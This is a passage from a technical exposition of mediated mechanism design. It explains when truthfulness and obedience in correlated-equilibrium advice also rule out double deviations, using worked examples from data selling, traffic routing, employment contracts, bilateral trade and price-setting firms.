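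1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A merchant gains 1 by offering the right product and loses up to α if the competitors offer it too, so α measures how intense competition is. The margins and the state are mutually independent. The seller also charges for the advice, but the payment depends only on the reports and the state, so it does not affect obedience.

Let A_i be the product that the seller recommends to merchant i, and suppose that the merchant hears "offer product k". The competitors' effect on π_i is the same whatever merchant i offers, so it drops out of the comparison. The margin v_i multiplies both sides and drops out as well. Obeying is best if product k is at least as likely to be right as the other product, given the advice:

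P(ω = k and A_i = k | v_i) ≥ P(ω = 1 − k and A_i = k | v_i).

Now add P(ω = 1 − k and A_i = 1 − k | v_i) to both sides. The left side becomes the probability that the advice is right. The right side becomes the probability that the state is 1 − k, which does not depend on v_i because margins and the state are independent. The inequality must hold for both k = 0 and k = 1, so obedience is equivalent to

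P(A_i = ω | v_i) ≥ P_max, where P_max is the larger of P(ω = 0) and P(ω = 1).

The advice must be right at least as often as the best guess from the prior. Suppose that 70% of consumers prefer product 1 and that the advice is right 68% of the time in either state. A merchant who hears "product 0" then believes there is only about a 48% chance that product 0 is right, because product 1 was more likely to begin with. The merchant therefore offers product 1 after either recommendation, so the advice is useless.

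The condition applies to each merchant's advice separately and averages over the competitors' margins. The seller can therefore give a merchant wrong advice when the competitors report certain margins, as long as the advice is right often enough overall. Obedience for every type profile, covered in the section on ex post conditions, would not allow this averaging.

### Good for the group, bad for the individual

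Recommendations often fail because the designer adds up everyone's payoffs while each player considers only their own. Suppose there are two merchants, α = 1.5 and both states are equally likely. Each merchant has a downstream payoff of −0.5 if both offer the right product and 0 if both offer the wrong one. With equal margins, the merchants would do best as a group if both offered the wrong product. But if the seller always recommends the wrong product, each merchant can work out the right one and will offer it.

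When margins differ, the best plan without obedience gives a merchant the right advice only if v_i ≥ 1.5 · v_j, where v_j is the competitor's margin. Suppose margins are exponentially distributed with mean 1. A merchant with a margin of 0.3 would then get the right advice only when the competitor's margin is at most 0.2, which happens 18% of the time. The merchant would be right 82% of the time by doing the opposite.

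Bonatti and colleagues derive the best plan that satisfies obedience. It gives this merchant the right advice whenever the competitor's margin is below the median of about 0.69, because a competitor with a low margin loses least from that advice. The advice is therefore right half the time, which is just enough for obedience.

The seller can steer merchants towards the wrong product half the time only because the merchants don't know which product is wrong. A mediator has no such advantage in a version of the prisoner's dilemma from Aumann's 1987 paper. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets 0. A coin toss that picks one player to defect would give each an expected payoff of 3. But a player told to cooperate does better by defecting whatever the other player does, so the only correlated equilibrium is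 for both to defect.

Traffic planners face the same conflict when the fastest plan overall sends some drivers on slower roads. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023) studies a planner who observes road conditions and privately recommends a route to each driver. For two roads whose delays rise linearly with traffic, it gives conditions on the random delays that are sufficient for obedient recommendations to achieve the lowest total travel time.

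### Bad advice and mistaken beliefs

Advice can also fail because the designer recommends a bad action too often. If a government tells a firm to invest with probability p_G in the good state and p_B in the bad one, and the two states are equally likely, the firm obeys "invest" only if

p_B ≤ x · p_G,

where x is the gain from investing in the good state. With x = 0.9, a government that recommends investing in every state goes past this limit. The advice carries no information, the firm expects to lose 0.05 by investing, and it never invests. In trying to get the last 10% of bad states, the government loses all the investment it had.

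A designer who goes right up to such a limit relies on the players having exactly the beliefs the calculation assumes. Hu and Ferguson give an example with two roads and two states. In state 1, road 1 takes no time and road 2 takes 2 units. In state 2, road 1 takes 2 units and road 2 takes 1. The planner can only recommend road 1 to everyone. If q is the probability of state 1, the slack is 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, so drivers obey if q is at least 1/3. The planner's prior is exactly 1/3, but a driver who thinks q is 0.3 expects 1.4 units on road 1 and 1.3 on road 2, and so disobeys.

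Hu and Ferguson show that a planner can avoid this problem by recommending, in each state, routes that form a Nash equilibrium for that state. No driver would want to switch even if they knew the state, so their beliefs about it don't matter. However, travel times may be longer. As the planner allows for a wider range of beliefs, the lowest total travel time that obedient advice can achieve never falls and may rise.

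Players may also be mistaken about the mechanism. The definition of obedience assumes that they know the rule μ, since they need it to interpret their recommendations. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) drops this assumption. In one example, two firms decide whether to expand in a market with room for only one expansion. An analyst always tells both to stay small, but each firm believes that the advice comes from the best correlated equilibrium, in which the other firm sometimes expands. Given that belief, staying small is optimal, and each firm earns 5 instead of the 14/3 it would get in that equilibrium. The plan is not a correlated equilibrium, and it works only while the firms don't know how the analyst chooses the recommendations.

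## Truthfulness: when reporting one's type honestly is best

Truthfulness requires that no player can gain by reporting a false type and then doing what the mediator recommends. Written out in full, the condition is

Σ p(t_-i, ω | t_i) · [μ(a | t_i, t_-i, ω) − μ(a | t_i', t_-i, ω)] · u_i(a, t, ω) ≥ 0 for every type t_i and every report t_i',

where the sum runs over t_-i, ω and a. If the mechanism charges for its advice, the player compares payoffs after subtracting the payments.

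The inequality assumes that everyone obeys, including the player who lied. This is harmless in an auction, where the auctioneer carries out the outcome. It matters when players choose their own actions, because a player who poses as another type gets advice meant for that type and may gain more by using it differently than by following it. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025) studies a seller who offers a menu of advice at different prices. It calls an item responsive if the type it is meant for finds it optimal to follow every recommendation. A buyer of another type who picks the same item may prefer a different action. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, therefore require Bayesian incentive compatibility, which also covers players who lie and then disobey.

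### What a report buys

A report can change the advice that a player receives and the advice that everyone else receives. The market driver's lie to the routing app did both at once, but the two effects can also come apart. In the data-seller model of Bonatti and colleagues, merchants with private profit margins buy advice on which product to offer, and each loses when a competitor also offers the right one. Suppose again that there are two merchants, that α = 1.5, that both products are equally likely to be right and that margins are exponentially distributed with mean 1. Under the obedient plan that is best for the merchants as a group, a merchant's report has these effects:

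| Reported margin | Own advice is right | Competitor's advice is right | Expected downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 26% | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 63% | 11% | 0.47 |

Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.3 doesn't improve a merchant's own advice, which is no better than guessing either way. It still helps the merchant because it makes the competitor's advice much worse. If the advice were free, every merchant would therefore exaggerate. A designer who checked only how a report changes the reporter's own recommendation would miss this incentive.

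### Payments when payoffs are proportional to type

Truthfulness takes a simple form if a player of type v ≥ 0 has the payoff v · π_i(a, ω) minus a payment, and if the types and the state are all independent of one another. Let Π(v') be the expected downstream payoff of a player who reports v', and P(v') the expected payment, when everyone obeys. By independence, both depend on the report but not on the player's true type. Truthfulness then requires

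v · Π(v) − P(v) ≥ v · Π(v') − P(v') for every type v and every report v'.

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two products that are equally likely to be right. The buyer's type is either 1 or 2, and the payoff is the type if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. The seller's advice is right 50% of the time after a report of 1 and 80% of the time after a report of 2. The better advice is worth an extra 0.3 to type 1 and an extra 0.6 to type 2. For both types to report truthfully, the seller must charge between 0.3 and 0.6 more after a report of 2. If the seller charged only 0.2 more, type 1 would gain 0.1 by claiming to be type 2. If the seller charged 0.7 more, type 2 would gain 0.1 by claiming to be type 1.

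For any two types v > v', the same reasoning gives

v' · [Π(v) − Π(v')] ≤ P(v) − P(v') ≤ v · [Π(v) − Π(v')].

No payment can satisfy both inequalities if Π(v) is less than Π(v'). If the seller in the example gave the better advice to type 1, type 2 would report honestly only for a discount of at least 0.6, but type 1 would lie to get any discount above 0.3. The expected downstream payoff must therefore never fall as the reported type rises.

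The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare derive the same bounds for a firm that sells a product in two qualities. They show that a profit-maximizing firm sets the price difference at the upper bound, which is 0.6 here.

Having more types restricts the choice of payments. Suppose the buyer's type can be any number from 1 to 2, and the advice improves from 50% to 80% once the reported type reaches 1.4. Buyers just below 1.4 must prefer the cheaper advice and buyers just above it must prefer the better advice, so the difference in price must be exactly 1.4 · 0.3 = 0.42.

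The general formula comes from treating each report as a line. A player who reports v' and obeys gets v · Π(v') − P(v'), which is a straight line in the true type v with slope Π(v'). Under truthfulness, the honest payoff V(v) is the height of the highest of these lines at v, so V is convex and its slope at v is Π(v). Adding up the slopes from the lowest type v_0 gives V(v) = V(v_0) + ∫ Π(s) ds, and therefore

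P(v) = P(v_0) + v · Π(v) − v_0 · Π(v_0) − ∫ Π(s) ds,

where both integrals run from v_0 to v.

Together, this formula and a non-decreasing Π are sufficient for truthfulness. If type v reports a lower type v', its loss is the integral of Π(s) − Π(v') from v' to v, which cannot be negative when Π never falls. The same argument applies to higher reports. Bonatti and colleagues take the result from Roger Myerson's 1981 analysis of auctions, and the MIT notes trace the method to James Mirrlees's 1971 study of optimal taxation. The notes also prove a version for payoffs that are not proportional to type, provided that higher types gain more from each increase in what they receive.

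In the two-merchant example, a merchant who reports 0.9 pays about 0.78 more under the formula than one who reports 0.3, even though neither gets advice better than a guess. The extra payment is for the bad advice the competitor receives. Bonatti and colleagues also find that when the seller maximizes revenue, some merchants who gain nothing from their own advice still pay to limit what their competitors learn.

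The formula does not determine P(v_0), the payment of the lowest type. Its upper limit depends on what happens to a player who refuses to take part. A merchant who refuses still has to compete, so the seller can threaten to give all the other merchants the right advice, which leaves the refusing merchant as badly off as possible.

### Honest reports without payments

If the seller cannot charge, truthfulness requires the expected downstream payoff Π to be the same for all positive types, because otherwise every merchant would choose the report with the highest Π. When types differ only in how much they value the same thing, a designer without payments cannot use reports to give more to those who value it most.

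A designer can still separate types that rank the options differently. Suppose the routing app sends drivers who report "airport" by the motorway and drivers who report "market" by the back road. These are the roads the drivers chose in equilibrium without an app, so neither type gains by claiming the other destination. The risk of meeting the other driver on the motorway deters market drivers from reporting "airport". However, both types would do better with the coin-tossing app, which ignores their reports.

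### One receiver with two actions

A sender who advises a single person, the receiver, can use reports only to tailor the advice to that person. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) study whether such tailoring helps a sender who cannot pay. The receiver gets ω − r by acting, where ω is the state and r is a private cost, and 0 otherwise. The paper compares persuasion mechanisms, in which the sender asks for r and adapts the advice to the answer, with experiments, in which the messages depend only on the state. It proves that for any incentive compatible persuasion mechanism, some experiment gives every type of receiver the same expected payoff and the same probability of acting, so the sender gains nothing by asking for r.

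For example, suppose an adviser wants a firm to invest in a project whose value ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm's cost is either 0.6 or 0.7. The adviser could ask for the cost and use the following rule:

- A firm that reports 0.6 hears "invest" whenever ω is above 0.3.
- A firm that reports 0.7 hears "invest" only when ω is between 0.525 and 0.875.

A firm with a cost of 0.6 expects to earn 0.035 whichever cost it reports, so it has no reason to lie. A firm with a cost of 0.7 breaks even if it is honest and would lose 0.035 on average if it claimed a cost of 0.6 and obeyed the recommendation. When they report honestly, the firm with the lower cost invests 70% of the time and the other invests 35% of the time.

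The adviser can achieve the same result by publishing a rating. The rating is "strong" when ω is between 0.525 and 0.875, "weak" for all other values above 0.3, and "negative" below 0.3. The project is worth 0.7 on average after a strong rating and 0.6 after a weak one. A lower-cost firm is therefore willing to invest after a strong or weak rating, and a higher-cost firm only after a strong one.

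The proof uses the same lines as the payment formula. A receiver with cost r who reports r' and obeys expects m(r') − q(r') · r, where q(r') is the probability of hearing "act" and m(r') is the expected value of ω, counted as zero whenever the advice is not to act. As Kolotilin and colleagues point out, q corresponds to the probability of a sale in an ordinary market, and m to the payment. The honest payoff is again convex in r, and it lies between what the receiver could get with no information and what they could get by knowing ω. The paper shows that for every convex function between these limits, some experiment produces it. The slope of the function also gives the probability that each type acts, which is all the sender needs to work out their own payoff.

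The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- There is one receiver, who chooses between two actions.
- The receiver's payoff is linear in the state.
- The sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the receiver's action and the receiver's payoff, with weights that may depend on the type.
- The receiver's type is independent of the state, and both sides share a prior about the state.
- The sender commits to the mechanism in advance and cannot use payments.

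The paper also allows many receivers if they do not affect each other's best choices. In its main application, a government decides which media outlets to ban. The theorem implies that the government would not gain from being able to restrict each reader to one outlet.

*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) extends the equivalence to receivers for whom paying attention is costly. The receiver privately knows this cost and the cost of acting, and chooses an effort that determines how likely they are to see the message. For every incentive compatible menu, a single experiment still leads each type to choose the same effort and action as under the menu.

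### When asking a single receiver helps

The equivalence can fail if the receiver has a third action. Suppose a firm can invest nothing, a little or a lot, and more investment is better when ω is higher. One type wants to invest a little once ω reaches 0.2 and a lot once it reaches 0.6. Another type has thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8. An adviser who offers a menu can tell each type where ω lies relative to its own two thresholds. The adviser would have to reveal where ω lies relative to all four thresholds to give both types this information publicly.

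Under the menu, a third type with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 has to choose one of two pairs of thresholds, and neither suits it well. With the public information, it can use 0.2 for the first decision and 0.8 for the second. If ω is uniform and both decisions matter equally, this removes four fifths of its loss compared with knowing ω exactly. The menu can therefore keep this type less informed without withholding information from the others, which no experiment can do. The supplement to the paper by Kolotilin and colleagues generalizes this example and shows that the sender can strictly gain from such menus.

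Candogan and Strack (2021), in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, show that with one receiver and more than two actions, a sender who does not ask for the receiver's type may get as little as 1/n of the best possible payoff, where n is the number of types. They also find that the binding incentive constraints may be between types that are far apart, so it is not enough to check whether each type wants to imitate its nearest neighbours, even if higher types always gain more from higher actions.

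With only two actions, asking the receiver to report their type can still help if the receiver's payoff is not linear in the state or in any transformation of it. This requires at least three states, because Kolotilin and colleagues show that with two states, some experiment reproduces any given incentive compatible mechanism state by state.

Asking the receiver to report its type can also make the sender's problem easier to solve. Castiglioni and colleagues consider a receiver with any finite number of types and actions. Without reports, even finding a plan that guarantees the sender a fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. With reports, the sender can find the best menu by solving a linear program whose size grows polynomially with the number of types, states and actions.

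### Why neither truthfulness nor obedience implies the other

Suppose the seller gives free advice to a buyer of type 1 or 2. The advice is right 50% of the time if the buyer reports type 1 and 80% of the time if the buyer reports type 2. A buyer who reports honestly cannot do better than follow the advice, so the mechanism is obedient. It is not truthful, because a type 1 buyer would rather report type 2 and get the better advice.

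Now suppose that the advice is right only 10% of the time after a report of 1 and 40% of the time after a report of 2, and that the higher report costs 0.45 more. The expected downstream payoffs again differ by 0.3, and the extra payment is between 0.3 and 0.6, so the mechanism is truthful: reporting honestly is best for buyers who follow the advice. But the mechanism is not obedient, because a buyer who does the opposite of the advice is right 90% or 60% of the time.

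In the model of Kolotilin and colleagues, truthfulness implies obedience if the mechanism always tells a receiver with cost 0 to act and never tells a receiver with cost 1 to act. Acting regardless of the advice is then the same as claiming a cost of 0 and obeying, and never acting is the same as claiming a cost of 1 and obeying. Truthfulness rules out any gain from these lies, and doing the opposite of the advice never helps because the receiver's payoff is linear. This argument doesn't apply to the buyer in the example, because neither report leads the seller to recommend the same product every time.

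## Double deviations: lying first and disobeying afterwards

Bayesian incentive compatibility, in Myerson's sense, adds protection against double deviations to truthfulness and obedience. Written out in full, it requires

Σ p(t_-i, ω | t_i) · [μ(a | t_i, t_-i, ω) · u_i(a, t, ω) − μ(a | t_i', t_-i, ω) · u_i(δ(a_i), a_-i, t, ω)] ≥ 0

for every type t_i, every report t_i' and every rule δ, where the sum runs over t_-i, ω and a.

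The inequality is the obedience condition when t_i' is the true type, and the truthfulness condition when δ follows every recommendation. Bayesian incentive compatibility therefore implies both.

The definition does not require a liar to obey. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) makes this explicit for agents who learn new private information over time, with a condition that requires obedience after a truthful report but allows any feasible action after a false one. A mechanism can be incentive compatible even if every liar would disobey it, as long as the most a liar could get from the advice does not exceed the honest payoff.

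### A truthful and obedient mechanism that fails

Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a single player chooses 0 or 1. Type A earns 1 by matching the state, type B earns 1 by mismatching it, and both earn 0 otherwise. The mechanism observes the state but relies on the player to report their type. If the player reports A, it recommends the matching action with probability 3/4 and the mismatching action with probability 1/4. If the player reports B, it always recommends the mismatching action.

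| Plan | Type A's expected payoff | Type B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly and obey | 3/4 | 1 |
| Report honestly and do the opposite | 1/4 | 0 |
| Lie and obey | 0 | 1/4 |
| Lie and do the opposite | 1 | 3/4 |
| Take the same action whatever the advice | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The mechanism is obedient, because an honest player who follows the advice gets 3/4 as type A or 1 as type B, while either type gets only 1/2 by ignoring it and less by reversing it. It is also truthful, because lying and then obeying lowers type A's payoff to 0 and type B's to 1/4. But if type A reports B, the recommended action is certain to mismatch the state, so type A can take the other action and get 1. Type B has no profitable deviation.

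The truthfulness check does not detect the problem because the actions recommended after a report of B are the worst possible for type A, but the recommendations reveal the state perfectly. If the mechanism carried out the actions itself, type A could not use this information and would report honestly.

One way to repair the mechanism is to make the advice equally accurate after both reports. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that the advice is right for the type that the player reports, and suppose both are at least 1/2. A type A player gets q_A from honesty and q_B from lying and reversing the advice. A type B player gets q_B from honesty and q_A from the same double deviation. Deterring type A requires q_A ≥ q_B, and deterring type B requires q_B ≥ q_A, so the two must be equal. The designer can raise type A's accuracy to 100%, lower type B's to 75%, or choose any common level in between.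 At a common level of 75%, a type A player who reports B would still reverse the advice but would get 3/4, the same as from honesty.

The other repair is to charge extra for the better advice. Let P be the extra price after a report of B. Type A reports honestly if 3/4 ≥ 1 − P, or P ≥ 1/4. Type B reports honestly if 1 − P ≥ 3/4, or P ≤ 1/4. P must therefore be exactly 1/4. A designer who checked only truthfulness and obedience would accept any P between −3/4 and 3/4, including a discount for the better advice.

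The price has to be exact because both types value accuracy equally. If type B earned 2 instead of 1 from a right choice, the better advice would be worth an extra 1/2 to type B and an extra 1/4 to type A, and any price difference between 1/4 and 1/2 would work.

### Hidden ability and hidden effort

Contract theorists meet the same problem when an employer does not know a worker's ability or effort. The employer offers a menu of contracts, one for each level of ability, and recommends an effort level with each. A worker can choose a contract meant for a different level of ability and then work more or less than recommended.

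Suppose a salesperson of ability t can close a deal with probability a by making an effort that costs them 500a²/t dollars. Ability is either 1 or 2. The employer offers these two contracts:

- For ability 1, a bonus of $400 for closing the deal, with a recommended probability of 0.4.
- For ability 2, a bonus of $300 and an extra $50 in fixed pay, with a recommended probability of 0.6.

Each recommendation is the best choice for the type it is meant for. The table gives the salesperson's expected pay minus the cost of effort, leaving out the fixed pay that both contracts include:

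| Plan | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the right contract and follow its recommendation | $80 | $140 |
| Choose the other contract and follow its recommendation | $50 | $120 |
| Choose the other contract and the best effort under it | $95 | $160 |

The menu is truthful and obedient, but both types gain from a double deviation. The less able salesperson takes the higher fixed pay and lowers the probability of a deal to 0.3. The more able one takes the larger bonus and raises the probability to 0.8.

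Adjusting the fixed pay cannot repair this menu. The extra fixed pay for ability 2 must be at most $35 to deter the less able type and at least $70 to deter the more able type. This conflict arises because the recommended probability rises too slowly with ability. The more able type needs only a $300 bonus to reach 0.6, so the contract for that type has the weaker incentives. If the employer recommended at least 0.8 to the more able type, that contract would need a bonus of at least $400, and some level of fixed pay would then deter both types.

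Chade and Swinkels (2021), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, study this problem for a risk-averse worker with a continuous range of abilities and efforts. If the employer could enforce effort, it would be enough that recommended effort never falls as ability rises. They show that when effort is hidden, recommended effort must rise at a strictly positive minimum rate wherever pay varies smoothly with reported ability. Otherwise a worker could gain by understating their ability and then working harder than recommended.

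Their method, which they call decoupling, begins by ignoring double deviations. For each type, effort level and level of worker welfare, they find the cheapest pay scheme that motivates that effort. They then use these costs to choose efforts as if ability were the only thing hidden. Finally, they put the corresponding pay schemes back into the menu. The resulting menu solves the full problem only if no worker gains from a double deviation, so they look for conditions that guarantee this. The published version (Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels 2024) adds an algorithm that computes and checks the decoupled solution.

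### Prescribing an action after every lie

*Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) addresses double deviations with an extended recommendation schedule. An ordinary direct mechanism recommends one action for each reported type. The extended schedule prescribes an action for each combination of true type and reported type, including those that arise only when someone lies. These extra entries record what each liar would do. They are a tool for analysing the contract, since the employer does not know when a worker has lied.

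For a mechanism that gives advice, the schedule lists the best response to every recommendation after every lie. In the matching example, the best response for a type A player who reports B is to do the opposite of the advice. The designer then only needs to compare honesty with one plan for each false report, instead of with every possible rule δ.

In the paper, a worker chooses a probability distribution over levels of output, at a cost that depends on the worker's type. The cost must be smooth enough for small changes in the distribution and in the type to have well-defined effects. To check whether a set of recommendations can work, the employer proceeds in four steps:

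1. Calculate how much each honest type must earn, net of effort costs, so that small lies do not pay.
2. Find the pay schemes that make the recommended distributions optimal and give each type this amount.
3. Work out the best response of each type to the contracts meant for the others.
4. Check that no type gains from a large lie followed by that best response.

The fourth step uses a generalized monotonicity condition. Let c(s, a) be the cost of action a to type s, c_s its derivative with respect to the type, and a*(s, t') the best action for type s under the contract meant for t'. The paper writes θ for the true type, θ̂ for the report and μ for the chosen distribution. The condition is

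∫ [c_s(s, a*(s, t')) − c_s(s, a*(s, s))] ds ≥ 0 for every true type t and every report t',

where the integral runs from t' to t.

To see where it comes from, suppose an honest worker of type t' keeps the same contract while their ability rises gradually to t. They always choose the best action for their current ability, so a small rise in ability helps them only by lowering that action's cost. Adding up these savings gives the extra payoff, compared with an honest type t', that type t gets by posing as t'. The same calculation for workers who always choose the contract meant for them gives the extra payoff that type t gets by being honest. The integral is the second amount minus the first.

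In the sales example, a salesperson with the $400 bonus earns $80 if their ability is 1. If the employer could hold the probability of a deal at 0.4, a rise in ability from 1 to 2 would save $40 in effort costs, and the salesperson would earn $120. A salesperson who can adjust their effort gains $80 from the same rise and earns $160. The ordinary truthfulness check uses the $120 figure, while the generalized condition uses the $160 figure.

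The method requires every liar to have a best response, which may not exist when there are infinitely many actions. Castro-Pires and colleagues show that the employer can achieve the same outcomes with pay that never falls as output rises and has no jumps that would leave a worker without a best response.

They also give an example in which the threat of double deviations reduces the menu to a single contract. If the employer could enforce the probability of high output, it would pay fixed wages that vary with the worker's type. When both type and effort are hidden, the best menu gives every type the same base pay and bonus. Workers still choose different levels of effort, but the employer gains nothing from asking about their ability.

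### A mediator between a buyer and a seller

In some settings, the mediator cannot give any informative advice. In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Fan, Shen and colleagues consider a seller who knows an item's quality q and a buyer who knows their own taste t, which is independent of q. The seller's cost is kq, where k is positive, and the item is worth α(q) · t to the buyer, where α is positive and increases with quality. A mediator who knows neither q nor t asks both players for reports, quotes each a price that depends only on that player's own report, and recommends whether they should trade. The players pay only if they trade.

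The paper proves that every incentive compatible and obedient mechanism in this setting either always recommends trade or never does. The argument starts with the seller, who knows both their cost and their price and so learns nothing useful from the advice. A seller whose price exceeds their cost wants to trade whatever the mediator recommends, and one whose price is below their cost never wants to. The mediator can vary the advice only if the price equals the cost.

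A seller can also claim whichever quality brings the highest price and then agree to trade regardless of the advice. To prevent this double deviation, the mediator must offer the same price to all sellers who trade at a profit, and this price cannot exceed the cost of any other seller. Since costs rise with quality, the mediator has to recommend trade below some quality cutoff and no trade above it, whatever the buyer reports.

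The advice therefore does not depend on the buyer's report, so all buyers must pay the same price, or they would all claim the taste with the lowest price. Suppose quality q and taste t both range from 1 to 2, quality is uniformly distributed, the item is worth q · t to the buyer and the cutoff is 1.5. A buyer who hears "trade" infers that average quality is 1.25, so the buyer with the lowest taste will pay at most 1.25. A buyer who hears "no trade" infers that average quality is 1.75, which makes the item worth 3.5 to the buyer with the highest taste, who will follow the advice only if the price is at least 3.5. No price meets both conditions, and the same conflict arises at every other cutoff.

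The proof relies on a strong version of obedience, in which a player who disobeys a "no trade" recommendation trades at the quoted price. But in the model, both players must consent to a trade, and a seller who obeys "no trade" would refuse. If obedience is defined by considering one player's deviation while the others obey, ignoring "no trade" would have no effect. The impossibility result is therefore convincing only for markets in which one side can complete the deal at the quoted price after the mediator has advised both against it.

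Fan and colleagues show that informative advice is possible if the mediator can veto trades, because no one can then disobey a recommendation not to trade. The mechanism that maximizes the mediator's revenue recommends trade when quality is below a threshold that rises with the buyer's taste.

Informative advice is also possible without a veto if the seller's cost is the same for every quality. The mediator can then pay the seller exactly this cost, which leaves the seller indifferent to trading. Suppose the cost is 2 and that taste and quality are both uniform between 1 and 2. The mediator's best mechanism recommends trade to a buyer with taste 1.75 if quality is at least 4/3, at a price of about 2.67. The buyer's expected payoff is about 0.167. If the buyer instead claimed a taste of 2 and then bought regardless of the advice, the price would fall to 2.50, but the expected payoff would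 fall to 0.125 because the buyer would lose the benefit of the more selective advice.

### Competing firms that report to a mediator

Dai and Merotto ask when a mediator can help players who each have private information and want to raise their own actions when others raise theirs. For example, a landlord can charge more if competing landlords do. The mediator has no information of its own and cannot use payments. Types are independent draws from the same continuous distribution on a bounded interval. If A is the total of the other players' actions, player i's payoff is

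(k + φ · t_i + ρ · A − a_i/2) · a_i + (m + ψ · t_i) · A,

plus a term that depends only on the player's type. The paper writes θ_i for the type and α and β for the constants k and m. With n players, ρ lies between 0 and 1/(n − 1). Here φ measures how a player's type affects their own best action, which is k + φ · t_i + ρ · A, and ψ measures how it affects the direct benefit from the others' actions.

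These payoffs make double deviations easy to describe. A player of type t who reports t' and hears a recommendation should add φ · (t − t') to it. A liar who does this expects, apart from the term that depends only on type,

½ · (k + φ · t + ρ · Ā(t'))² + (m + ψ · t) · Ā(t') + ½ · σ²(t'),

where Ā(t') is the expected total of the others' actions after report t', and σ²(t') is the variance of the recommendations that this report produces. The first two terms are what the player would earn from the others' expected actions without hearing any advice. The last term is the value of the advice, which is higher when the recommendations vary more with what the others will do. It depends only on the report, so the mediator can use informative advice much as a seller uses payments, to compensate players whose honest reports lead others to act less favourably. But the players must also be willing to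 follow that advice.

Dai and Merotto call communication informative if it changes the outcome that the players would reach without a mediator. They prove in their first theorem that informative communication is impossible for every distribution of types if and only if φ · (ρφ + ψ) is negative, meaning that the types who prefer higher actions for themselves benefit less from higher actions by others. Obedience requires others' expected actions to be higher, on average, for the types who take higher actions, because players want to match what they learn about one another. Truthfulness requires others' actions to be higher for the types who benefit more from them. When these two conditions favor opposite types, both can hold only if others' expected actions are the same after every report, so the players learn nothing that would change their choices.

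This applies to firms that compete on price and have private information about their costs. A firm with higher costs wants to charge more, but it benefits less from a competitor's high price because it earns less on each extra sale. Without payments or outside information, no mediator can get such firms to share useful information about their costs.

If φ · (ρφ + ψ) is zero or positive, the second theorem says that informative communication is possible if and only if

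|t̄ − t_ext| > |G| / (ρ|φ| / (2 · (1 − ρ(n − 1))) + |ρφ + ψ|),

where t̄ is the mean type and G is the mean type's marginal gain from higher actions by the others when nobody communicates. The extreme type t_ext is the lowest type if φ · G ≥ 0 and the highest type otherwise.

Obedience fixes the average of the others' expected actions across types, so if some types get higher actions, others must get lower ones and need better information to compensate. The extreme type is the easiest to compensate because it cares least about the loss. The proof shows that if this type is too close to the mean, truthfulness always requires the recommendations to vary more than obedience allows. If it is far enough away, the mediator can satisfy both conditions by asking players only whether their types are above or below a cutoff and, when all are below it, sometimes revealing this.

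A simplified version with two types shows how this works for firms with private information about demand. Two firms each have a marginal cost of 8. A firm that charges a_i while its competitor charges a_j sells d_i − a_i/2 + a_j/4 units. The intercept d_i is the firm's private information and is either 2.5 or 21.5, with equal probability. The mediator recommends these prices:

- A firm that reports high demand always hears 31.19.
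- A firm that reports low demand hears 8.67 if its competitor also reports low demand, and 14.30 otherwise.

Each price is the best response to what the firm knows, so the recommendations are obedient. A firm with low demand can make its competitor charge more on average by reporting high demand, but it then learns nothing about the competitor's demand. If it lied and obeyed, it would charge 31.19 and sell nothing. A truthfulness check, which assumes that the firm obeys after lying, would therefore greatly overstate the loss from lying. After lying, the firm's best price is about 12.19, which gives it an expected profit of 8.76. It would expect 10.02 if it reported honestly and 7.35 without the mediator. A firm with high demand also does best by reporting honestly, and earns more than it would without the mediator.

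The same plan fails if the two possible intercepts are 6 and 18. The firm with low demand then has a larger profit margin, so it gains more when its competitor's price is high. It expects to earn 26.86 if it is honest and 28.54 if it claims high demand and then chooses its own price. Both examples have a mean intercept of 12. For continuous distributions with that mean, Dai and Merotto's condition requires the lowest intercept to be below 4.

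Whenever the mediator can induce honesty and obedience in this model, every type of every player does at least as well as without communication. However, the mediator can never reveal all types to everyone, because players would then receive equally valuable information whatever they reported and would have nothing to lose by lying to influence the others. The total payoff is also lower than it would be if the mediator could verify types, unless revealing nothing would be optimal even then.

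Payments relax some of these limits. Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2023), in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination*, study similar games in which a designer observes a common state, such as market demand, and sells recommendations to firms. They assume that types, states and actions follow a joint normal distribution. If the price is the same for every report, the designer can prevent double deviations only by giving firms information about the state and none about their competitors' types. Dai and Merotto explain that under a normal distribution the recommendations vary equally after every report, so the designer cannot use better information to reward honesty. If prices can depend on reports, the designer can get honest reports while giving firms the obedient recommendations that maximize their joint profits. But payments that depend on reports do not help in the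 case covered by Dai and Merotto's first theorem, because obedience and truthfulness still require the other players' actions to favour opposite types.

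## When separate checks of truthfulness and obedience are enough

With three types and four actions, a player of a given type has 767 alternatives to the honest-obedient strategy. Checking truthfulness and obedience separately takes only 14 inequalities per type, two for the possible lies and 12 for the pairs of a recommended action and an alternative. These checks are enough in some games, but in others they miss profitable double deviations, in which a player both lies and disobeys.

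Checking truthfulness and obedience separately is enough if, after every recommendation, a player who has lied about their type wants to take the same action as the type they imitated. Obedience means that the imitated type wants to follow the recommendation, so the liar does too. Truthfulness means that lying and then following the recommendation gives no higher payoff than being honest, so the player can't gain by lying.

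To check this directly, a designer can put the false report into the obedience slack:

Σ p(t_-i, ω | t_i) · μ(a_i, a_-i | t_i', t_-i, ω) · [u_i(a_i, a_-i, t, ω) − u_i(a_i', a_-i, t, ω)] ≥ 0,

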